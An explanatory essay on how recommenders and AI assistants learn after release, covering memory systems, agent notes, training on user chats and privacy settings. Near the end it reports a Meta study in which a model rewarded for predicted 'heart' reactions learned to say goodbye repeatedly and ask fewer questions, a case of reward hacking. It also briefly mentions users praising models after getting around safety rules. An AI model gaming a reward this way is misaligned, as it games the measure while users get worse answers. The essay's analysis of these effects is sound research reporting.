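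Kuaishou has published the longest series of A/B tests. Its first generative recommender, described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), roughly matched the old multi-stage system by itself. With a second model choosing among its suggestions, it increased time in the app by 0.54% on the main service and 1.24% on a lighter version. These gains are small, but Kuaishou has 400 million daily users on the two services and can detect a change of 0.1%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the next version increased average engagement again but reduced views of new videos by 44.7% and 36.7%.

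Large models are too slow to run for every request, so Kuaishou now combines a slow model with a fast one. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) found that a slow reasoning model increased revenue in a ten-day test, and that combining it with the fast recommender worked best. In *OneLatent* (2026), a user's recent behaviour triggers a "model refresh", which runs the large model again on the updated history, without retraining it, and stores new suggestions for the fast system to use. In a test in September 2026, this design increased advertising spending by 5.157% in one part of the app, and Kuaishou has since given it to all users there.

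Such gains compare a new design with an old one, and both usually learn from users, so they don't measure how much a product learns. Yandex's model increased the number of active users by 4.53%, but the control group had a working recommender too. The revenue gains of up to 8.4% in *CS3* were also measured against a working recommender, and they come from changes to the model's structure. ByteDance's live test of online against batch training, which dates from 2022, comes closest to measuring the learning itself.

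### Why this is harder for assistants

Recommenders get a lot of feedback quickly. Every video a platform shows produces a label without the user rating anything, even if she only scrolls past. A chat assistant usually has less evidence of whether it helped. If a user closes the window after it explains a tax rule, she may have been satisfied or given up, and a mistake might not come to light until the tax office writes to her months later. A click clearly records what a user did, though it is also an imperfect sign of what she wanted.

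Recommenders also benefit more than assistants from learning quickly. A new video may be popular for only a day, and Liu and colleagues note that a user's interests can shift within minutes, whereas language hardly changes. An assistant doesn't need frequent updates to its knowledge of grammar or arithmetic.

In a recommender with vectors for users and items, a click on a knitting video mainly changes the vectors for that user and that video. An AI assistant has no separate set of weights for knitting, so training on one kind of conversation may change its answers on unrelated subjects, which makes every update harder to test. A bad recommendation also tends to do less harm than bad medical advice, and engineers can see within hours whether people are watching less.

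I don't think separate vectors are essential, because Yandex updates shared weights every ten minutes. The models it compared had between 264 million and 659 million weights, far fewer than a large assistant has, and they perform one narrow task with a measurable result. An assistant used for a similarly narrow task, such as suggesting code that a programmer accepts or deletes, has some of the same advantages.

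### Meta AI chats as a signal for feeds and advertisements

Conversations with an assistant can also change what a recommender shows. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts, videos and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, somebody who chats with Meta AI about hiking might start seeing hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. The change covers voice and text, and Roytburg (2025) reported that it includes chats in Messenger and on the company's Ray-Ban Display glasses.

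Meta says that it doesn't use conversations about religion, health, political views, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics to show people ads, but this promise doesn't mention recommended posts. Chats on WhatsApp don't affect a person's other accounts unless she has linked them in Meta's Accounts Center. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* reports that Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and gave users elsewhere no way to opt out. Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, also reported that there would be no opt-out.

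In the announcement, Meta describes chats as another signal, alongside likes and posts. This suggests that chats are mainly added to the user's history, although the ranking models could also learn from how people with such chats respond to later suggestions. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time. That figure is an upper limit on reach because it includes people in the excluded countries. Meta did not disclose how long updates take or how much a chat changes a feed.

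*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) explains that Instagram's privacy policy of 16 December also lets Meta use what it collects across its products to personalise its AI features. In June 2026, Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced that, from July, what people buy or play on other businesses' sites could affect their feeds and Meta AI's answers, as well as the ads they see, in the United States and a number of other countries. Meta removed the setting that let people disconnect this activity from their accounts, but extended another so that they could refuse its use for both ads and other content. If buying a tent from another shop changes what Meta shows someone, that is personalisation but not learning after release, because the buyer didn't do anything with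 Meta's product.

*Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026), a November news report from 日本時事新聞, compares four companies' answers to a Japanese government review of how they handle user information. Meta confirmed that it uses adults' conversations with Meta AI for advertising, which the review recorded as a change from the year before. Google said it doesn't use the content of Gemini conversations to target ads, and TikTok said it doesn't use conversations to personalise ads. LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN, shows ads that match the user's current question. These ads respond only to context, but in August the company was considering using past conversations as well, which would mean the system learns from its users.

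## Memory in assistants and agents

Memory doesn't change a model's weights, so what an assistant learns through memory depends on which facts the product saves and whether it adds them to the context when they are relevant.

### One fact, from first mention to later use

Suppose that in May the user in London asks her assistant how to cancel her broadband and mentions that she is moving to Lisbon in September. In October she opens a new chat and asks the assistant to find a plumber. What has to happen for it to look in Lisbon?

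The product must first save the fact. In the simplest design, the model saves it during the conversation, usually after a clear cue such as "remember that I'm moving". She gave no such cue, because her question was about broadband. A background process that reviews her chats afterwards is more likely to catch the move, since it can compare several conversations before selecting what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* covers both designs in its account of how ChatGPT's memory developed.

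The product then has to condense what it has found. If someone exchanges 2,000 words a day with an assistant, that adds up to 730,000 words in a year, and a 1,000-word profile can hold about 0.14% of them. Both lengths are made up for illustration, but any short profile has to leave out nearly everything. Her paragraph about the contract, the removal firm and the new flat might be shortened to "moving to Lisbon in September 2026".

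A note that a user is "moving to Lisbon" in September 2026 is out of date by October. If the system only adds notes, its list may contain both "lives in London" and "moving to Lisbon", with no indication of which one applies. A system that revises its notes can replace them with "moved to Lisbon in September 2026". Similarly, OpenAI says the newest version of ChatGPT's memory rewrites a note about a July trip to Singapore in the past tense once the trip is over.

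Next, the product selects what to show the model. It can put a profile into every new chat, so the model has the note about Lisbon whatever she asks. It can also search its records when she asks a question. A common method converts the question and each stored passage into vectors, then retrieves the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A search for "plumber" could easily miss a conversation about broadband that contains the only relevant fact.

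Claude keeps a set of saved topics, and on paid plans it can also search past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of text and adds what it finds to the context. Users can see each search as a step in the conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the response. Some common factual questions now get a "fast answer" that uses neither past chats nor memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date this feature to April. Estimates of memory's reach will therefore be higher if they count people with memory switched on than if they count answers that memory affects.

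Finally, the selected text enters the context, and the model processes it along with her question. ChatGPT can also use it to write a better web search, for example by adding "Lisbon" to her request for a plumber. The model may still fail to use the note, or use it where it doesn't apply. For example, if she has kept the London flat and its boiler breaks, the model could search for a plumber in Lisbon by mistake.

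A failure in writing a fact to memory, condensing it, selecting it or using it looks much the same to the user. If each stage worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the fact would reach the answer in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. A test that scores only the final answers can't show which stage failed.

### ChatGPT's three memory systems

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's users in February 2024. By September, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it was available to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users. This first system kept a list of "saved memories", short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. Users could ask for a note or let ChatGPT pick up a detail by itself, but in practice the system relied on strong cues. The notes also became outdated. If a user once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore, ChatGPT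 could still treat her as being there after she had gone home.

In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of what it calls "dreaming", a background process that creates a set of memories from a user's chat history, so the user no longer has to ask ChatGPT to remember something. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first. Free users followed in June 2025 with a lighter version, which drew on recent conversations and provided only short-term continuity. OpenAI kept the list of saved memories alongside dreaming, which it says was never good enough to work alone.

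OpenAI introduced the third system on 4 June 2026. Its background process now maintains the whole memory store, combining information from many conversations and revising it as time passes. Plus and Pro subscribers also got twice the memory capacity. Those who prefer the old list can switch back to it.

OpenAI compared the three generations on questions it designed itself. One set tested whether the model recalled facts about the user, such as which underwater camera she owns. Another tested whether it followed her preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third tested questions whose right answer changes as time passes. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the scores for the last two generations, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

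| Test | 2025: saved memories and first version of dreaming | 2026: new version of dreaming | Gain | Reduction in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% | 14.9 points | 46% |
| Preference adherence | 55.3% | 71.3% | 16.0 points | 36% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% | 22.9 points | 48% |

These are large gains for one year, and the biggest is where the old notes were weakest. The new system still fails on about a quarter of the questions that depend on time and more than a quarter of those about preferences.

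The gains come from comparing one memory system with another, so they don't measure how much ChatGPT learns compared with having no memory. That difference is probably much larger for factual recall, because a model without memory has no record of which camera somebody owns. It may be smaller for preferences, since some meal suggestions will suit a vegetarian by chance. OpenAI also chose questions for which memory mattered, and most people ask plenty for which it doesn't, so a score of 82.8% doesn't mean that memory improves 82.8% of answers.

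OpenAI ran these tests itself, and in its written account it doesn't say how many questions it used or whether the same language model answered them for every generation of the memory system. The choice of model could matter quite a lot, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model more than once over the period, and a better model will make better use of the same notes. If each memory system was tested with the model in use that year, some of the improvement came from the model.

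The compute required has also limited who gets the full system. A saved note takes almost no compute until somebody uses it, whereas a background process has to go through the chats of hundreds of millions of people, including many who will never notice the result. OpenAI cut the compute needed to provide dreaming to free users roughly fivefold, and says this is why it could start offering them the feature.

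The extent of that rollout is unclear. The June launch covered Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and the Free and Go plans to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI wrote on 12 June that the update was still rolling out, and had not announced its completion in its release notes up to 30 October. On its October help page, OpenAI still describes both the new and the old systems and warns that features vary by plan and region. It is safer for an estimate to treat the newest system's reach as unknown. Some form of memory reaches many more users, because free users have had saved memories since September 2024.

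The update delay is also undisclosed, since OpenAI doesn't state how often the background process runs.

### Claude, Gemini and other assistants

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude's memory in which Claude saves notes on individual topics during a conversation. The older version, which a small number of organisations still have, summarises a user's conversations in the background and refreshes the summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The next conversation starts with the new date, even though nobody asked Claude to remember it.

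This cuts the update delay from up to a day to the time between two chats. It may also make the choice of what to keep worse, since a process that runs later has more conversations to compare. Anthropic's description of the change doesn't include scores like OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell which design gives the assistant better memory.

The same update gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, access to the memory built from a user's chats. If a user has explained in chat how her team defines its metrics, Cowork can apply those definitions when it prepares a quarterly presentation. Cowork can also save anything that comes up during the task to the shared memory. This works only when Cowork runs in the cloud, and The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that the shared memory doesn't include Claude Code.

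Google has extended Gemini's memory in stages. At first, users had to save facts to a list themselves or ask Gemini to refer to an earlier chat. Google later added a setting that lets Gemini draw on past chats without being asked, and its announcement for Canada confirmed that the setting was on by default. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that memory from past chats was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. Europe got it later, also on by default, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Gemini stores details such as a person's name, job, hobbies and location, and uses them when the model identifies them as relevant.

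| Assistant | What memory can draw on | Default | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories and custom instructions; on some plans also files and connected apps | On unless the user opts out; the new version is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | Correct or delete memories, view sources, turn memory off, use a temporary chat |
| Claude | Topics saved from chats and from Cowork tasks in the cloud; on paid plans also a search of past chats | On for personal plans; varies for organisations | Read, edit or delete topics, pause or reset memory, turn it off for one chat, use an incognito chat |
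| Gemini | Past chats and saved instructions; other Google apps if the user connects them | On for past chats; off for other apps until the user opts in | Edit or delete saved information, delete chats, disconnect apps, use a temporary chat |

Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also remember details from earlier conversations. Meta introduced this in January 2025 and the other two companies followed in April, each with a way for users to delete what the assistant had stored. The launch terms are a poor guide to how assistant memory works in late 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all changed their systems considerably since then.

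Default settings affect how many people use memory, because many people never change them. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owner decides whether memory is available at all. If it is, memory starts switched on for each member in most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, while in older ones each member has to turn it on. Two firms with the same plan could therefore have very different shares of staff using memory, and the overall share should rise as new organisations join. The companies' help pages give the defaults but not the proportion of people who keep them, so we can't tell from the defaults how many people use memory.

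The first column of facts in the table also mixes learning with personalisation that doesn't involve learning. If ChatGPT finds the Lisbon address in an email from her letting agent, that doesn't count as learning, because the email didn't come from her use of ChatGPT. The same goes for ChatGPT's Computer History, an optional feature for Macs that records what a person does in selected apps and websites. Past chats do count as learning, because she had them with ChatGPT itself.

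Gemini lets people upload their chat history from another assistant, and Claude has an experimental tool for importing and exporting memories. After an import, Gemini may give a new user quite personal answers based on, for example, two years of using ChatGPT. A test that only compares answers with personalisation on and off would count the effects of emails, imports and past chats all as learning. To isolate the effect of past chats, the tester has to start with a new account, connect nothing to it and build up its history through conversation.

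Memory can also be limited to part of an account. ChatGPT offers "project-only" memory, which keeps a project's conversations from affecting chats outside it, and outside chats from affecting the project. A consultant could use this to keep one client's plans out of another client's report. Claude also gives each project its own memory, but what it learns there can appear in ordinary chats unless the user turns this off. If a fact doesn't appear in a new chat during a test of memory, the reason may be that it belongs to a project.

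### What users can see and delete

Suppose the move to Lisbon falls through, and the user wants ChatGPT to forget about it. She opens the memory summary, finds the line about Lisbon and chooses "Don't mention this again". This makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject, but it doesn't delete the information from its original source.

To remove the information about her move, she has to delete every copy. If ChatGPT stored it as a saved memory, she has to delete both that memory and the chat where she first mentioned the move. Deleting only the chat doesn't necessarily remove a memory ChatGPT made from it, and deleting only the memory leaves the words in the chat, where a later search may find them. There may also be copies in archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deletions can take a while to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories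 for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

She can't confirm the result from the summary, because OpenAI says it doesn't include everything memory can use. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to show the sources behind a personalised answer, such as an old chat or a saved memory, but this list may also be incomplete.

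Gemini has a similar problem when a fact exists in two places. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If they only disconnect the app, the fact may remain in a past chat, and if they only delete the chats, Gemini may find it in the app again. After a user deletes the original email or photo, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

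In November 2026, Google began offering a Memory summary that lets people see, correct and delete what Gemini remembers. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, welcomes having this information in one window because it was hard to keep track of before. Officially, the feature is for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan. But Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country, though not in the mobile app. Google's list of eligible users was evidently either out of date within days of the launch or wrong from the start.

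Claude's store is easier to inspect. Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears in a list of topics, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. But here too, deleting a chat does not delete the topics that came from it, so she would have to delete the Lisbon entry as well as the conversation.

When a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from any chats still in their history, including those from when memory was off. Claude ignores conversations that took place while memory was paused. Someone who turns memory off to discuss something private and later turns it back on is therefore better protected in Claude, unless they used a temporary chat in ChatGPT. In both products, resetting or deleting memory removes more than turning it off does.

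The companies also keep some facts out of memory. By default, Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. A user can allow these topics, for instance so that Claude accounts for her gluten allergy in recipes, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Some information isn't saved even if she asks, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Claude may therefore learn less about someone who mostly discusses her health than about someone who uses it equally often but mostly discusses work.

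In a workplace, the organisation's owner can turn off Claude's memory for everyone. Claude then stops using the existing entries but keeps them. Members can't view or delete them while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns it back on. Some organisations also limit how long they keep data. In the newest version of Claude for organisations, a memory that hasn't changed for longer than that limit can be deleted without the user doing anything.

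ChatGPT also makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. OpenAI treats this as separate from personalisation. It should make no difference for most questions, but it means that ChatGPT still retains some context with memory off.

If a researcher deletes one note and still sees its effect, a second copy is a more likely explanation than a change in the weights. Temporary chats provide a cleaner comparison because they don't create or update memories. But since August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to let a temporary chat use their existing memories, so the researcher has to check that the chat is unpersonalised before starting.

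### Agents that keep notes on how to do tasks

An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, can also keep notes about its work. These notes may have little to do with any one person. Suppose an agent has to extract clauses from a law firm's old contracts, and its usual tool fails on one type of file. After several attempts, it finds that converting the file first works. If it saves a note about this, it can convert such files first next time instead of repeating the failed attempts.

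Users can teach some agents directly. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Record & Replay, a Mac feature of its coding product Codex. A user demonstrates a procedure once, such as downloading a regular report, and Codex turns it into a reusable skill. This is a clear case of learning after release, though the user decides when it happens.

Claude Code writes some of its notes automatically. It keeps a folder of text files for each software project, where it records things like the commands that build the program, the causes of earlier bugs and corrections from the developer. The developer can read, edit or delete these files. At the start of a session, the product loads the beginning of an index file into the context, and Claude can open the other files when it needs them. Most of the notes therefore stay out of the context until they are useful, but Claude has to recognise from the index that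 a file is worth opening.

Anthropic has built a more elaborate system for companies that run many agents. Its Claude Managed Agents service lets developers run agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. In May 2026, Anthropic added a feature that it also calls "dreaming", though it does a different job from OpenAI's. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews records of past sessions and the agents' existing notes for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on and shared team preferences. The process then reorganises the notes for later sessions.

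Reviewing many agents' sessions together can reveal problems that no single agent could find. If five agents each fail once on the same type of file, each has a record of one odd failure, but a review of all five sessions shows that they share a problem. Agents that never had the problem can then use the lesson too. In the contracts example, one lawyer's difficulties on Monday could change what her colleagues' agents do on Tuesday, with no change to the model's weights.

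It also means that a bad lesson can spread. The conversion that worked for one contract might silently remove footnotes from others. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) says that customers choose how often the process runs and whether it updates the notes automatically or waits for a person to review the changes. A reviewer could catch the missing footnotes before every agent adopts the method. Because each customer chooses these settings, an outsider can't infer the update delay or whether a person approves changes from the product's name.

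The company Harvey uses Managed Agents for legal drafting. According to Anthropic, Harvey's agents used dreaming to remember workarounds for particular file types and tools, and completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests.

If a completion rate is the share of tasks that the agents finish, it can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise must have started from no more than about 17%. The agents might have gone from 15% to 90%, which would transform the product, or from 2% to 12%, which would leave it failing at most tasks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the starting or final rate, the number and type of tasks, what counted as completing one, or whether the comparison was with agents that had ordinary memory or none.

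A low starting point would fit the kind of lesson Harvey describes. When one obstacle blocks most tasks, a single note on avoiding it can produce an enormous gain, and further notes will add much less. It also matters whether Harvey tested the agents on the same tasks they had learned from. An agent that repeats a saved solution has learned something useful, but it may do no better on a new type of document. Harvey's figure is good evidence that notes can help a great deal in some settings, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical agent improves.

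Other figures in the same announcement don't measure memory. Anthropic reports that task success improved by up to 10 points with a feature called "outcomes", in which a separate grader checks the agent's work against written criteria and sends it back for another attempt. The agent improves its answer within one task but carries nothing over to the next unless it also saves what it learned.

Independent tests show more modest learning from experience. Many memory benchmarks only test whether a system can find facts in a long conversation. Ai, Tang and colleagues designed *MemoryBench*, first released in October 2025, to test whether systems get better at tasks as they receive more user feedback. They simulated the users and feedback across several subjects, languages and kinds of task. Specialised memory systems did not consistently beat a plain search through past records, and the researchers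 considered the results far from satisfactory.

Those results come from 2025 models and memory systems, and today's agents may well use their notes better. A comparison with plain search is still the right thing to ask Harvey and other customers for. If an agent does just as well by searching its old sessions, the benefit comes from keeping the records, and the scheduled review adds cost but little learning.

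## User chats as training data for later models

If a company trains its next model on a user's chats, those chats can influence the answers everybody gets, which a stored memory doesn't do. The companies behind most big consumer assistants have permission to train on chats by default, but there is little public evidence of how much this improves the assistants.

### From a chat to the next model

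Suppose the user in London has left model training switched on when she tells the assistant to put the day first in dates. The company stores the conversation and tries to remove what identifies her before using it for training. According to its article *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic automatically separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and filters or obscures sensitive data. These steps don't guarantee anonymity, because a chat that mentions a rare job, a sick relative and a move to Lisbon could identify someone without naming them.

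The conversation can then become training material in several ways. A reviewer can write a better answer for the model to imitate. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. A company can also use a thumbs-down as a label that makes similar answers less likely. Or it can keep only the user's question, have the model write new answers, and score them by its own standard, so that users influence what the model practises but not what counts as a good answer.

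Engineers train a new version of the model on these chats together with much other data, and staff test it before release. The training can be quick. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that one round of reinforcement learning on a Meta assistant took one to two days on 256 specialised chips. Most of the delay between a chat and the release of a model trained on it probably comes from collecting data, waiting for the next training run and testing the result.

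Release dates give a rough idea of the total delay between a chat and the release of a model trained on it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and was serving GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. That is five version numbers in about eight months, so a chat that just missed one version might wait a little under two months for the next. If OpenAI stopped adding chats three months before each release, which is only an assumption, the delay would be about three to five months. It could be much longer, because a company can train new models on a chat for as long as it stores it. Meta says only that it adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis, which doesn't narrow this range for its own assistant.

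### What six privacy policies allowed in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the policies for six American chatbots: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find the notices that users see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, plus some new ones for model training. A second team member checked each person's coding.

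The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, though the documents from May 2025 clearly supported this for only four of them. Anthropic still trained on chats only if users opted in at that time, and the researchers included it because it announced a change before they published. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in Nova saying that Amazon may review and keep interactions to improve its services, including AI models.

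All six companies appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had the loosest limits on how long they kept chats, while Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default. Deleting a chat doesn't undo any training that has already used it.

The findings on children are less certain. King and colleagues report that four companies appear to include children's chats in training. Google said it did so for teenagers who opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred this because the companies accepted users from age 13 and described no separate treatment for them. But the paper's summary table lists Amazon as not allowing teenagers to have accounts, so the inference about Amazon is weak. Microsoft said it excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't accept under-18s, though it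 didn't check new users' ages.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic was the exception among these companies. On 28 August it announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explains that new users would choose when they signed up and existing users in a pop-up window. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

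Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The descriptions probably differ mainly because the pop-up's "Help improve Claude" switch was already on, according to Tech2Geek, a site that publishes how-to guides. All users had to respond to the pop-up, but anyone who accepted the new terms without touching the switch would have allowed training.

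The change covered new chats, and old ones only if the user resumed them. Anthropic began keeping chats for five years if the user allowed training, compared with 30 days if they didn't. It promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. The terms covered Claude Code when used through a consumer account. They excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

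The start date is as useful as the default for estimating how much a model learned from user chats. A Claude model released before 28 August 2025 can't have learned from chats collected under these terms, and one released a few weeks later probably learned little from them. Before that date, Anthropic had some data from users who had opted in. Users can still choose whether their chats are used for training, according to the July 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

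### Settings and exceptions in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and turning it off doesn't affect a user's chat history. The setting is separate from memory, so a user can allow memory without training, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that the company may train on a user's saved memories as well as her chats if she allows both. A memory saved for one user could then influence the weights that everyone shares.

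Opting out of training has exceptions. If a user who has turned training off gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive work, whatever the user's training setting. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists similar exceptions for rated conversations and chats flagged for safety review. If a Gemini user has turned off the Keep Activity setting and then submits feedback, Google may use up to the last 24 hours of her chats. Turning the setting off also doesn't stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

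GitHub, which Microsoft owns, joined the other companies in March 2026, when it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. The data includes suggestions that programmers accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub says it honours earlier opt-outs and doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories. But it may train on code that Copilot processes while somebody is working in a private repository.

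Microsoft lets users of its general-purpose assistant, also called Copilot, opt out of training at any time. PolitiFact found no way for American users of Meta AI to opt out. The table below covers consumer accounts. Entries marked 2025 come from King and colleagues and may be out of date.

| Product | Training on chats | How a user can stop it | How long the company keeps chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
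| ChatGPT | On by default | Turn the setting off, or use a temporary chat | Some indefinitely (2025); temporary chats for up to 30 days |
| Claude | The user chooses; the 2025 pop-up had the switch on | Turn the setting off, or use an incognito chat | 5 years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days |
| Gemini | On by default (2025) | Turn Keep Activity off, or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
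| Microsoft Copilot | On by default (2025) | Opt out in settings | 18 months by default |
| Meta AI | On by default (2025) | No opt-out for American users | As long as Meta needs them (2025) |
| Amazon Nova | Allowed by a notice in the product (2025) | None specified (2025) | Some indefinitely (2025) |
| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | On by default since 24 April 2026 | Opt out in settings | Not stated in the announcement |

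OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all exclude business accounts from training by default, so an estimate based on consumer settings will overstate the share of total use that can become training data for a later model.

No company in the table has published an opt-out rate, whether as a share of users or of conversations. People rarely change defaults, so the rate may be low, but that is a guess. Suppose consumer accounts produce 70% of an assistant's use and people who have opted out produce 20% of that. Then 56% of all use would be available for training. Both inputs are invented, and even accurate ones would show only how much the company is allowed to use, when it might train on a tiny sample of that.

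If many users opted out, there would be less training data and it would be less varied, but the new model would still serve all its users, including business customers and people who opted out.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Han and colleagues describe in unusual detail how Meta used people's reactions to train its models. Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on an answer and add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one message in a thousand receives one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. This link was weaker for thumbs-up ratings.

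Meta first trained a separate model to predict hearts, using a million conversations, 10% of which had received one. Training minimized the same error used for predicting clicks in a recommender: −ln p after a heart and −ln(1 − p) without one, where p is the predicted probability of a heart. Only 0.1% of real messages receive a heart, so the model's score, P[Love], is better for ranking answers than for predicting the actual rate. The score also ranked whole models well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

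Han and colleagues then used P[Love] as a reward. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters wrote four answers to each question, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring answer, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The team also trained it in the same way on separate questions for helpfulness and safety, using rewards based on expert annotators' judgements. They made three versions with different weights on P[Love], keeping the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3. Users were randomly assigned to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

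| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The three versions differed in training only in the weight given to hearts, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of users' reactions. The aggressive version's 28% gain is convincing. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less convincing, because the published calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta assigned versions by user, not by prompt. If responses from the same person were similar enough to raise the required sample by about 17%, the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

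The model had mostly learned to be more cheerful. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

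The paper's summary says that the method increased hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows the aggressive version's helpfulness score falling by 16%. The score has no natural zero, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much worse the answers were, but they were clearly worse.

### How much a model can learn from feedback

Users rarely rate answers with a heart or thumb, but they often react in their next message by rephrasing the question, pointing out a mistake or asking for more detail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied these reactions in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. In the 109 conversations annotated by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

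Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many came from people who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. A company that rewarded its model for every praised answer would reinforce some of the behaviour it wants to prevent.

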